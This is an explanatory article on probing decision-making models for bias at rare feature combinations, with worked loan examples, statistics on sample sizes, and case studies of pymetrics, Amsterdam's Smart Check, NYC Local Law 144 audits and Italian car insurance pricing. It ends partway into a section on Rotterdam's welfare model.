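# Auditing models for bias at sensitive and rare combinations of features

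## What it means to probe a model for bias

To probe a decision-making model for bias, an auditor constructs inputs, submits them to the model, and compares its responses. Banks use such models to screen loan applications, employers to sort CVs, and courts to estimate the risk of reoffending. Most of the models are trained on historical records, and discrimination in those records can carry over into the decisions. Auditors usually look for it by comparing how often each group gets the favourable outcome in a set of ordinary cases. But ordinary data contain few or no people with certain combinations of a characteristic such as sex or race and unusual values of other features (a woman past retirement age who works full time, say), so auditors can learn little from this comparison about how the model treats them. Probing lets an auditor construct such a case instead of waiting for one to appear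 in the data.

### A loan model with four features

To an auditor, a model is a function that takes a list of features describing a person and returns a favourable or unfavourable decision. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) writes this function as f(a, z), where a holds the sensitive attributes and z holds all the other features. Sensitive attributes are characteristics, such as sex, race or age, for which unequal treatment is legally or ethically suspect.

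An invented loan model reads four features: sex, age, relationship status (husband, wife or single) and weekly working hours. It approves anyone who works at least 30 hours, except that husbands need only 20 and women over 60 need 45. In a trained model, these rules would be encoded in thousands of numerical weights, and the auditor would see only the decisions. Six people apply. The last column gives the model's decision on the same application with the sex switched.

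| Applicant | Sex | Age | Relationship | Hours | Decision | Decision with sex switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | male | 35 | husband | 40 | approve | approve |
| B | male | 50 | husband | 24 | approve | refuse |
| C | male | 28 | single | 25 | refuse | refuse |
| D | female | 33 | wife | 38 | approve | approve |
| E | female | 45 | single | 32 | approve | approve |
| F | female | 29 | single | 20 | refuse | refuse |

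The group gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions over a stated population. Here two of three men and two of three women get the loan, so the gap is zero even though the model applies different rules to men and women. If the threshold were 30 hours for everyone, only one of the three men would get the loan. The lower threshold for husbands means that B gets it too, which happens to make the two rates equal.

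The last column shows this. Each switched application is a probe, an input that the auditor constructs and submits to observe the response. An application and its switched version form a matched pair if they differ in the sensitive attribute and are otherwise equivalent under a stated rule. The pair is discriminatory if the two get different decisions, that is, if f(a, z) ≠ f(a′, z′). (In the software-testing literature, the related term is "individual discriminatory instance".) Of the six pairs, only the one built from B is discriminatory.

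"Husband" is a proxy for sex, meaning a feature that carries information about a sensitive attribute, and here it reveals the attribute completely. If an auditor changed B's sex but left "husband" in place, the model would apply the 20-hour bar and the pair would appear to show no bias. Akash and colleagues therefore change "husband" to "wife" whenever they change male to female, and the table follows the same rule.

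### Measuring a population, or choosing the inputs

An in-distribution audit tests the model only on cases drawn from the population it serves or learned from. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes such an audit for a credit system that the auditor can query but not inspect. A regulator tolerates a difference in approval rates up to a limit δ. The auditor submits cases from a fixed pool one at a time in random order, and after each response recalculates whether the results fit a gap above δ better than a gap within it. The audit stops when the evidence is strong enough either way or the query budget runs out. For models whose gap is close to δ, the budget often runs out before the evidence is strong enough.

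Probing a model means choosing the inputs to query it with, whereas this auditor draws them at random from a pool. Random draws measure how groups fare in that pool, but they never test a feature combination (a joint setting of two or more features) that the pool lacks. None of the six loan applicants is over 60, so an auditor could run six hundred more like them without triggering the 45-hour rule. Two chosen inputs reveal the rule, because the model refuses a single woman of 64 who works 40 hours but approves a single man of 64 with the same hours.

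The group gap and the share of discriminatory pairs can differ even when the data cover every combination of features. Suppose men and women have exactly the same mix of other features. Let b be the share of profiles on which the model approves only the man, and c the share on which it approves only the woman. The group gap is then |b − c|, because differences in opposite directions cancel, while the share of discriminatory pairs is b + c.

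Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, measured both quantities on randomly generated inputs with their tool Themis and found a case where the two differ widely. A decision tree that learned to predict income from US census data, by a method meant to avoid gender discrimination, had a group gap of 0.52 percent, but 11.27 percent of its profiles flipped when gender was changed. If these figures were exact, the tree would favour one sex on about 5.9 percent of profiles and the other on about 5.4 percent. However, the measurements contain sampling error. Galhotra and colleagues prove that the gap can't exceed the share of profiles that flip on the full set of possible inputs, yet the measured gap is larger than that share for several of the twenty systems they tested, by as much as 1.7 points. Errors of about that size probably affect the other figures too, but they are too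 small to explain a difference of nearly 11 points. The percentages also count generated profiles, in which very rare kinds of people have the same weight as common ones, so the share of real people affected may not be 11.27 percent.

A gap can also appear where no pair is discriminatory. Software that uses only income and savings will approve more older applicants than younger ones if older people have saved more, even though changing an applicant's age would not change the decision. Galhotra and colleagues cite the software Amazon used in 2016 to choose areas for free same-day delivery. It did not take race as an input, but it passed over minority neighbourhoods because other inputs served as proxies. Testing it on matched pairs that differed only in race would not have revealed this. An auditor who cares about outcomes in a population also has to measure the gap in that population.

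### Rare, absent and impossible inputs

Auditors most want to construct unusual cases, which can be rare, absent from the data, or impossible. A 19-year-old husband who works 70 hours a week is rare, but a lender with a million files probably has a few such applicants. An 81-year-old wife who works 50 hours a week could well exist without ever having applied for a loan, so she is possible but absent from the data. An applicant who works 170 hours a week is impossible, since a week has 168 hours. Auditors call an input off-distribution, or off-manifold, when it would occur very rarely or never in the population.

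Researchers who build artificial populations for transport simulations have terms for feature combinations that are missing from their data. In *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis*, Garrido, Borysov and colleagues (2019) distinguish all conceivable combinations, the smaller set that occurs in the population, and the still smaller set that appears in a survey. A combination that occurs in the population but not in the survey is a "sampling zero". One that cannot occur is a "structural zero", such as a child under five with a doctorate or a son older than his biological father (*Multiple Imputation and Synthetic Data Generation with the R package NPBayesImputeCat*, 2020).

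Sampling zeros are very common. In *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models*, Tang, Lu and Feng (2025) treated a South Korean travel survey of 1,066,319 people, described by 13 attributes, as a whole population. Its members had 264,005 distinct combinations of attributes, little more than one in a thousand of the roughly 197 million that the survey's categories allow. A random 5 percent sample, some 53,000 people, contained 30,820 of the population's combinations, or 11.67 percent. These were the common ones and covered 56 percent of the population, so about 44 percent of people had a combination that was missing from the sample. The absence of a combination from a data file is therefore poor evidence that nobody has it.

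Deciding which empty combinations are truly impossible is equally hard. Garrido and colleagues admit that some "impossible" combinations are only very unlikely ones that the modeller has decided to exclude. They mention the convention that children under 15 have no income, although some do. An auditor who adopts such conventions will exclude some real people from the test, but dropping them means submitting inputs that describe nobody. Researchers disagree about how much a discriminatory pair proves when its inputs describe nobody. The auditor therefore needs an estimate of each tested combination's prevalence, the share of the real population that falls in it.

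### What access an auditor needs

At a minimum, an auditor needs to be able to submit inputs and read the model's responses, and needs a list of the valid values of each feature, which programmers call an input schema. Themis works with these two things plus a chosen confidence level and margin of error. It doesn't need a record of who deserved a loan, because it compares the two responses in a pair with each other.

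Pitsiorlas and colleagues distinguish between access to a model's decisions alone, to its scores between 0 and 1, and to its logits, the raw numbers it converts into scores. Scores help in probing because the two members of a pair can have quite different scores but fall on the same side of the cut-off, and so receive the same decision.

The number of queries can become the tighter limit. Themis draws random profiles until z·√(p(1 − p)/r) falls below the chosen margin, where r is the number of profiles so far, p the proportion that flip, and z a constant set by the confidence level (2.58 for 99 percent). A margin of 5 points at 99 percent confidence takes about 660 profiles in the worst case, each with its switched version. A sample of that size will probably miss a fault that affects one profile in a thousand. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field,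 notes the low yield of random generation and describes the search algorithms that later tools use to find discriminatory pairs faster. Some of these algorithms need only queries, while others use the model's internals, such as its gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input.

Sample data are optional, but they give the auditor realistic starting points for pairs. Without them, the auditor has to estimate prevalence from an outside source such as a census.

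### Where the method comes from

Matched testing was first used to detect discrimination by people. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) recounts how civic groups and researchers in the United States worked together in the 1940s and 1950s to document discrimination that no statute yet prohibited. Riach and Rich (2002), in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, trace the controlled version to Britain, where a study that Daniel published in 1968 used matched pairs of actors to test landlords and employers. In 1969 Jowell and Prescott-Clarke used written applications instead, answering job advertisements with pairs equal in qualifications and experience. Later testers also rotated the letter styles between the groups so that style could not explain the result. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable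 than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with African American-sounding names. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* reports a much larger experiment, with more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies, in which distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a contact by 2.1 percentage points.

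In the paper test, two identical letters to one employer would arouse suspicion. Software avoids this problem because a tester can submit the same record twice with one field changed, and repeat this thousands of times. Galhotra and colleagues automated the experiment in 2017 with a tool called Themis. *FairLint-DL* (2026), which describes a related tool, credits them with starting the research on generating such tests at scale. Chen and colleagues counted 100 papers on fairness testing by 2023, 89 percent of them from 2019 or later.

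### The steps of an audit

Practice lags behind this literature. de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, interviewed 22 professionals at one South American software company and found mostly ad hoc testing, with no standard procedure. The workflow that Chen and colleagues set out for fairness testing in general, fitted to probing, comes to these steps:

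1. State the fairness condition: which sensitive attribute, which decision, and how large a difference between two responses counts as a violation.
2. If sample data exist, measure the group gap on them, as a baseline.
3. Choose the feature combinations to test, and estimate the prevalence of each.
4. Write down the matching rule, including what has to change along with the sensitive attribute, and build the pairs.
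5. Generate further probes, at random from the schema or with a search algorithm.
6. Apply a realism constraint, a rule or score that keeps probes close to cases that could occur, and keep a record of what it excludes.
7. Submit both members of every pair and log all four outcomes: both approved, both refused, only the first approved, only the second approved. Riach and Rich ask the same of employment tests, and without the full count nobody can tell flips in one direction from flips that cancel.
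8. Weigh the discriminatory pairs by prevalence and realism, and write the finding so that the model's owner can reproduce each pair.
9. After any repair, run the same pairs again together with fresh ones, and keep testing once the model is in use.

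## What audits of ordinary data miss

An in-distribution audit measures what happens to real people. If a lender approved 60 percent of men and 50 percent of women among its last 10,000 applicants, the auditor knows roughly how many women the difference affected, whether the cause was sex itself, a proxy such as "husband", or something nobody had thought of. The auditor doesn't have to invent applicants or argue about whether they could exist. Where the records include later outcomes, such as who repaid or whose welfare claim was correct, the auditor can also count wrong decisions. Probes alone can't reveal these, because invented applicants have no later outcomes.

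For common kinds of applicant this is usually the best available measure of harm. It works badly for unusual feature combinations.

### Too few cases

Suppose one in 2,000 of a lender's applicants is a self-employed woman over 60. A file of 10,000 records will contain five of them on average. The chance that it contains none is (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000, or about 0.7 percent. For a combination five times rarer, with one expected case, the chance of finding none is 37 percent.

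An auditor who finds no records with a given combination of features can still estimate an upper limit on how common it is. If its prevalence is p, the chance of seeing no case in n records is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5 percent once p exceeds roughly 3/n. After 10,000 records without a case, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the prevalence is below 0.03 percent. If the applicants are representative of a country's 50 million adults, up to 15,000 people in that country could still have the combination.

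An auditor learns little more from five cases than from none. Suppose the model approves half of the comparable men and refuses all five women. If it treated the women like the men, it would refuse all five one time in 32. It would be equally likely to approve all five, so the probability of a result this lopsided in either direction is one in 16, or 6.25 percent. Statisticians usually call a difference significant only when that probability is below 5 percent. By that standard, no set of decisions about these five women could count as evidence that the model treats them differently.

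The number an auditor does need follows from a standard formula. To tell an approval rate of 50 percent from one of 40 percent, at the 5 percent significance level and with 80 percent power (an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists), each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385 people.

At a prevalence of 0.05 percent, collecting 385 cases takes about 770,000 records. If the comparison group is so large that the auditor knows its approval rate almost exactly, about 190 women are enough, but finding them still takes some 380,000 records. Smaller differences require far more data. Distinguishing an approval rate of 50 percent from one of 45 percent takes about 1,560 people per group, and so some 3.1 million records.

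These figures also hold only if the auditor picked the combination in advance. An auditor who searches thousands of combinations will find large differences in some by chance and has to apply a stricter standard, which raises the figures further. In the South Korean travel survey that Tang, Lu and Feng used, a combination of the 13 attributes had about four people on average.

A matched pair avoids the problem because it doesn't estimate a rate. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, one pair is enough to show whether switching the sex changes that decision. The auditor can also build hundreds of variations of that pair.

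### Small regions in large groups

More data would cure scarcity, but it would not make the group gap sensitive to what happens in a small region of feature values. Let w be the share of a group that falls in the region. The group's approval rate is then

(1 − w) × (approval rate outside the region) + w × (approval rate inside it).

If a rare combination of features makes up a share w of a group, the model's behavior on that combination can change the group's overall rate by at most w, because the rate within the combination can only vary between 0 and 100 percent.

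The invented loan model from the previous section requires women over 60 to work 45 hours a week, while most people need only 30. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 female applicants are over 60 and work between 30 and 44 hours. Without the special rule, the model would approve 6,000 of the 10,000 women, including all 50. With the rule, it rejects all 50, but the approval rate for women as a whole falls only from 60 percent to 59.5 percent.

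Half a point is about the size of the random error in a rate measured on 10,000 people, and far below any threshold a regulator is likely to use. Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the most selected group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If men have an approval rate of 60 percent, the women's rate would have to fall below 48 percent, a drop 24 times as large as the one the special rule causes. With a million female applicants, 5,000 women would lose a loan and the auditor could measure the half-point drop precisely, but the ratio between the two rates would still be well above four fifths.

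In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) measure bias by the largest difference in average decision between any two groups. They note that disparities in regions of the feature space that hold a negligible share of the population barely affect this measure. That may suit a regulator who ranks problems by the number of people harmed, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to say whether the model treats any kind of applicant differently because of their sex.

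### Differences that cancel

An audit can miss bias against even large subgroups when the model treats them in opposite ways. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example in which half of a population is black and half white, and half of each group are men. A classifier approves black men and white women and refuses everyone else, so approval rates are equal when compared by race alone or by gender alone.

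| Approval rate | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Black and white together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor may find no gap between men and women, or between black people and white people, even when a model is unfair to a group defined by both race and gender. Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party, though it need not be deliberate. In their experiments, standard machine-learning methods produced similar violations on real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, summarises later experiments in which common methods for making models fairer often equalised the rates for each single attribute but left substantial differences between combinations of attributes.

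To catch such cases, Kearns and colleagues ask for fairness across a very large collection of subgroups. For each subgroup, let α be its share of the population and β the absolute difference between its approval rate and the overall rate. A model passes at tolerance γ if α × β ≤ γ for every subgroup in the collection. For Black women in the table, α = 0.25 and β = 0.5, so α × β = 0.125 and the model fails at any tolerance below 0.125.

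Checking every subgroup soon takes a lot of computation, since 18 yes-or-no attributes already give more than 260,000 groups. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a violation is about as hard as learning to predict the model's decisions from the sensitive attributes alone, which is a well-known problem. If a rule that uses only race and sex predicts the decisions sufficiently better than a constant guess, then either the people it picks out or the people it leaves out are a subgroup with an unusual approval rate. In the worst case no fast algorithm can find such a rule, but ordinary learning algorithms often do, and an auditor can use them to scan for subgroups.

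Because the measure multiplies by α, it has the dilution problem too. A subgroup with 0.5 percent of the population can't score above 0.005, however the model treats it. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that their definition lets an auditor ignore small groups, and they argue that anyone estimating from data has to. They are right about sampled records, which include too few people from small groups, as explained above. Their subgroups are also defined only by sensitive attributes. If age counts as sensitive, women over 60 could be a subgroup, but women over 60 who work 40 hours a week could not.

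*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of deployed hiring software, found that racial disparities in different jobs can offset one another when the results are pooled. It analyzed four years of records from pymetrics, a vendor whose models score job applicants on how they play a set of online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Among applicants who stated their race, the models recommended 58.3 percent of White, 56.8 percent of Hispanic, 53.3 percent of Asian and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The Black rate is 0.90 of the White rate, so the models as a whole pass the four-fifths rule, which requires a ratio of at least 0.80.

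Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact where a group's rate was below four fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests. By this standard, 10.62 percent of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.32 percent on Asian applicants.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
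|---|---|---|
| Selection rate relative to White applicants, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Further applications recommended if the rates there had been equal | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, an account of the study for general readers, explains the difference with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The two patterns offset each other when averaged. Grouping the study's positions by occupation was too coarse to prevent this. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group whose overall ratios fell below 0.8, to 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

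Only an in-distribution audit can supply the last row of the table, because constructed applications cannot show that some 40,000 real ones stopped at this stage. Bommasani and colleagues also found the disparity without constructed applications, by dividing ordinary data more finely. But each division leaves fewer cases in each part. A position had 2,404 applications on average, and about 60 percent of applicants had not stated their race. After leaving out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, they report results for Black applicants at only 772 of the 1,746 positions, and they expect that their totals understate the adverse impact for this reason. Dividing each position's applicants again by sex and age would have left many parts nearly empty, even with four million applications.

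Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none of them, and the records couldn't show whether these people had applied for the wrong jobs or would have failed everywhere. Answering that required querying the models, so at the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, most of which had never scored them. All 939 people for whom this worked got a recommendation from at least 52 models. This comes close to probing, except that the people were real and only the pairing of person and model was new.

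### When the population changes

The vendor, pymetrics, had tried to prevent these disparities. According to Bommasani and colleagues, it aims to remove bias from each model it produces, and outside researchers in a study it funded confirmed that the seven models they inspected had been trained under a constraint meant to do this. Some of the company's models still had an adverse impact in use. One possible reason is that the applicants differed from the people used to balance the models, although the study doesn't test this.

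Amsterdam's case is better documented because the city measured one model's bias before and during its use. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed Smart Check, which the city built to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The model used 15 features, none of them the applicant's sex or ethnic background, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city trained it on past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of welfare recipients.

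The city's audit was more careful than most. The city compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because an investigation can involve demands for bank statements and home visits. To find out which flags were wrong, it ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts investigate the flagged ones again, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.68 percent of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.70 percent of Dutch citizens, so non-citizens were about 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

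The city then retrained the model on reweighted data. Among the past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases it did the reverse. Afterwards the share of wrong flags was almost the same for both groups, but the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not tried to correct, grew wider. The city stated in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

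From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. This time, Dutch nationals were more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22 percent more likely than men. In most comparisons, the original model had disadvantaged the opposite group in the earlier test. The reweighted model also led to more investigations but did not find problems at a higher rate than caseworkers had. The city shelved it in November 2023.

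The cause of the reversal is uncertain. The applicants were new, investigations now had real consequences, and chance may have played a part because the data covered only three months of cases. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off score was too low because the training data contained far too many cases worth investigating. A low cut-off would explain the excess investigations, but would not easily explain why the bias changed direction. The newsroom could not see individual records because of privacy law, so the city ran the analyses for it. The city could not exactly reproduce all its own earlier numbers, but the discrepancies were too small to change the main results. A careful measurement on one year's applicants still failed to predict the bias among applicants two years later.

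Smart Check, like Amazon's delivery software, did not take the sensitive attributes as inputs, so a tester would have had to vary the features that served as proxies. The model's response to a fixed pair of inputs would have been the same in 2023 as in 2021, since it depends only on the model. But the number of real applicants who resembled the pair might have changed a great deal, and the city would still have needed current data to estimate it.

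### A rule that lets auditors leave out small groups

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to screen candidates with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each intersection of the two. The auditor then divides each rate by that of the most selected category to get an impact ratio. Because the audit must cover these intersections, it would expose a classifier that approves only black men and white women. But the rules don't require the audit to cover other characteristics, such as age, disability or working hours.

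The rules also allow an auditor to leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The auditor must justify the omission and still publish the number of applicants in the category and their selection rate. A worked example in the same document shows how much can depend on this. It has 2,571 applicants whose sex and race are known, in 14 intersectional categories. These are the most selected category, the two with the lowest ratios, and the two others that fall below the 2 percent line:

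| Category | Applicants | Share of data | Selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 16.0% | 215 | 1.000 |
| Black or African American men | 226 | 8.8% | 95 | 0.806 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women | 32 | 1.2% | 15 | 0.898 |
| Native American or Alaska Native men | 24 | 0.9% | 11 | 0.878 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 0.7% | 7 | 0.789 |

Only one of the 14 categories, Native American or Alaska Native women, has a ratio below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. The group is small enough for an audit to leave out, and the audit would then show every category satisfying the rule.

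The ratio of 0.789 for these 17 women is weak evidence, which is a good reason to omit it. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90. Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023) point out in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* that the exclusion is also consistent with the federal guidelines on employee selection. However, the cutoff for omitting a ratio is a percentage of applicants, while the reliability of a rate depends on the number of people in the category. In another worked example in the rules, a category of four people out of 168 applicants is above the cutoff, so the auditor has to report its ratio. In a pool of a million applicants, an auditor could omit the ratio for a category of 19,000 people, even though that is enough people to detect a difference of two percentage points.

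Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits under the law that they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 2 percent exclusion often removed the ratios for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders and for American Indians and Alaska Natives. Fifty-three percent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. An employer may keep using a tool with such a ratio because the law sets no minimum.

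Missing information affects small categories most. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far this could change the results. If a category has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and another *x* applicants are of unknown category, the category's true selection rate could be as low as *s*/(*a* + *x*) or as high as (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). The low figure assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the category and none were selected, and the high figure that all belong to it and all were selected. The city's example mentions 250 unknown applicants, so the rate for its 17 Native American or Alaska Native women could be anywhere between 3 and 96 percent. Under these extreme assumptions, 70 percent of the ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants have the same demographic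 mix as the known ones, the figure is 28 percent.

The worked example also pools applicants from several employers, the practice that concealed the disparities at pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues criticise the example for this and recommend that auditors measure each position separately.

The rules do allow constructed cases in some audits. They define "test data" as any data that don't come from real use of the tool, and they accept an audit based on test data if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. The summary must then explain why the auditor did not use historical data and how the test data came about. But the condition applies to the audit as a whole. In the rules' own example, an employer with three years of sufficient records may not rely on an audit that uses test data. If those records include only a handful of Native American women, the employer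 could voluntarily commission probes for them, but the probes could not replace the required audit.

So far, test data have done little to make up for what ordinary data miss. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16 percent of the audit reports used test data. Some auditors had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the scores contained no information about how the tool treats anyone. In other reports, the selection rate was identical for every group. Auditors would get useful test data by probing the tool itself.

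Gerchick and colleagues found published audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. The other companies did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under it. *Null Compliance* (2024) gave this situation its name.

The most detailed recent evidence on enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law is the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit, which covers July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city's department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department had received two complaints in two years. State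 auditors made 12 test calls about the law to the city's complaint line, and operators directed three of them correctly. Applicants can hardly complain about a tool if they don't know that it screened them, and they often don't, according to the Comptroller's announcement (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025).

The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including more proactive reviews. In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale told its clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. Stricter enforcement would probably lead to more audits with fewer errors, but auditors could still leave out the ratio for any category below 2 percent.

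## Choosing which combinations to test

An auditor can rarely test every feature combination, because each added feature multiplies the total. For the invented loan model, an auditor might try three ages (30, 50 and 64), four levels of weekly hours (15, 25, 40 and 50), and married or single, which makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 profiles. Testing each profile once as a man and once as a woman takes 48 queries. If the form also asked about occupation (10 kinds), savings (5 bands) and district (20), there would be 24,000 profiles. Rotterdam once used a model with 315 inputs to look for welfare fraud. Even if each input had only two possible values, there would be about 7 × 10^94 combinations.

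The auditor has to choose which combinations to test, and will miss bias in the others. Some auditors start with combinations they already suspect, for example because of a complaint. Others use past decisions to choose the groups, or spread their tests evenly over the features.

### Suspicions from law and complaints: Italian car insurance

Anti-discrimination law usually determines which sensitive attributes to vary, and complaints often show where to look for bias. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace*, Udo Enwereuzor, an adviser at an Italian non-profit who has Italian and Nigerian nationality, phoned a car insurer twice in 2002 and got a different price when he gave a different nationality. In 2010 a Tunisian citizen who had lived in Italy since 1992 sued an insurer over a 30 percent surcharge. Italy's insurance regulator and its anti-discrimination office then asked insurers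 to stop pricing by nationality, and in 2014 the regulator asked them to stop pricing by country of birth too. EU law already prohibited pricing by gender.

Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, checked whether insurers had complied by collecting quotes from a popular price comparison website that requires drivers to enter their gender and birthplace. Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, repeated the audit with a different choice of profiles.

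| Feature | Values in July 2020 | Values in January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | female, male | female, male |
| Birthplace | Milan, Rome, Naples, Romania, Ghana, Laos | Milan, Rome, Naples, Morocco, China |
| Age | 18, 25, 32 | 25, 32 |
| City of residence | Milan, Rome, Naples | Milan, Naples |
| Car | new with small petrol engine, old with large diesel engine | the same |
| Distance per year | 10,000 km, 30,000 km | the same |
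| Claims history | 6 classes | 4 classes |
| Marital status, education, profession | held fixed | 3 × 2 × 2 values |
| Profiles tested | 2,160 | 7,680 |

Besides the two sensitive attributes, Fabris and colleagues varied features they expected to affect the price a lot. They limited the cars to best-selling models so that the profiles would resemble ordinary drivers. The values in the table for 2020 combine in 2,592 ways. They left out a sixth of these combinations because they put an 18-year-old in a powerful car, which Italian law forbids.

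Laos was chosen as a rare value, since only 69 of its citizens lived in Italy. As Fabris and colleagues point out, most insurers can't have had enough Laotian drivers to estimate their risk, so any surcharge for them probably reflected someone's judgement, perhaps inadvertent, rather than statistics.

Prices on the site also change for reasons unrelated to the driver. To limit the effect of these changes, the team requested the 12 quotes that differed only in gender and birthplace one after another, in random order. In the later part of the experiment, they repeated the first query of each dozen at the end to measure how much the price for an identical profile changed. The cheapest quote changed by more than €5 in 7 percent of these control pairs.

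The table gives the median surcharge for drivers born elsewhere, compared with otherwise identical drivers born in Milan.

| Birthplace | 2020, cheapest quote | 2020, average of five cheapest | 2024, cheapest quote | 2024, average of five cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | €10 | €7 | €8 | €2 |
| Naples | €27 | €53 | €29 | €113 |
| Romania | €17 | €39 | not tested | not tested |
| Ghana | €57 | €84 | not tested | not tested |
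| Laos | €56 | €78 | not tested | not tested |
| Morocco | not tested | not tested | €125 | €252 |
| China | not tested | not tested | €103 | €128 |

For gender, the median difference in 2020 was zero. But the cheapest quote differed by more than €5 in 22 percent of the pairs, three times as often as in the control pairs, with some differences favouring women and others men. Much of this came from differences in which insurers appeared on the page. Among the pairs with the largest differences in men's favour, the insurer with the man's cheapest quote was missing from the woman's results 84 percent of the time. Drivers aged 18 also saw fewer quotes than drivers aged 32, 7.1 on average compared with 9.8. An auditor who compared only the prices of insurers that appeared for both drivers would have missed the effect of these missing quotes.

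Four of the nine insurers did not seem to use gender or birthplace, so insurers can evidently price policies without them. AlgorithmWatch's reporter repeated the method, identified four insurers whose prices varied with birthplace, and got answers from two. Genertel denied using place of birth and said that entering unreal data creates an unreal profile, which its system may price differently. The researchers replied that their profiles were plausible, and that by Genertel's reasoning any driver not already in an insurer's database would get an invalid quote. Mps said that people who live away from their birthplace have fewer accidents. Drivers born abroad all live away from their birthplace, so if Mps is right, insurers should charge them less, but on the comparison site they mostly paid more.

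In the later audit, testing new features meant testing fewer values of the old ones. Adding marital status, education and profession multiplied the number of profiles by 12. Keeping all the old values would have required nearly 26,000 profiles, and the website had begun to block automatic queries. Rondina and colleagues therefore dropped some values, including age 18. Drivers of that age had seen the fewest quotes in 2020, and the researchers couldn't tell whether that had changed. They also replaced Ghana and Laos with Morocco and China, whose citizens form the largest African and Asian communities in Italy. The new results concern far more people, but they can't show how insurers treat drivers from birthplaces for which insurers have almost no data. Only the figures for Rome and Naples can be compared between the two years, and even those come from partly different profiles.

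Both teams' main tables pool each comparison over all the other features. Rondina and colleagues leave combinations of sensitive attributes to future work.

### Profiles based on interviews: welfare in Rotterdam

Rotterdam's welfare model had 315 inputs, too many for anyone to test every combination. From 2017 to 2021 the city used the model to give each of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a risk score, and it investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how Lighthouse Reports tested the version from 2020 and 2021. The city gave Lighthouse Reports the model and, by accident, its training data.

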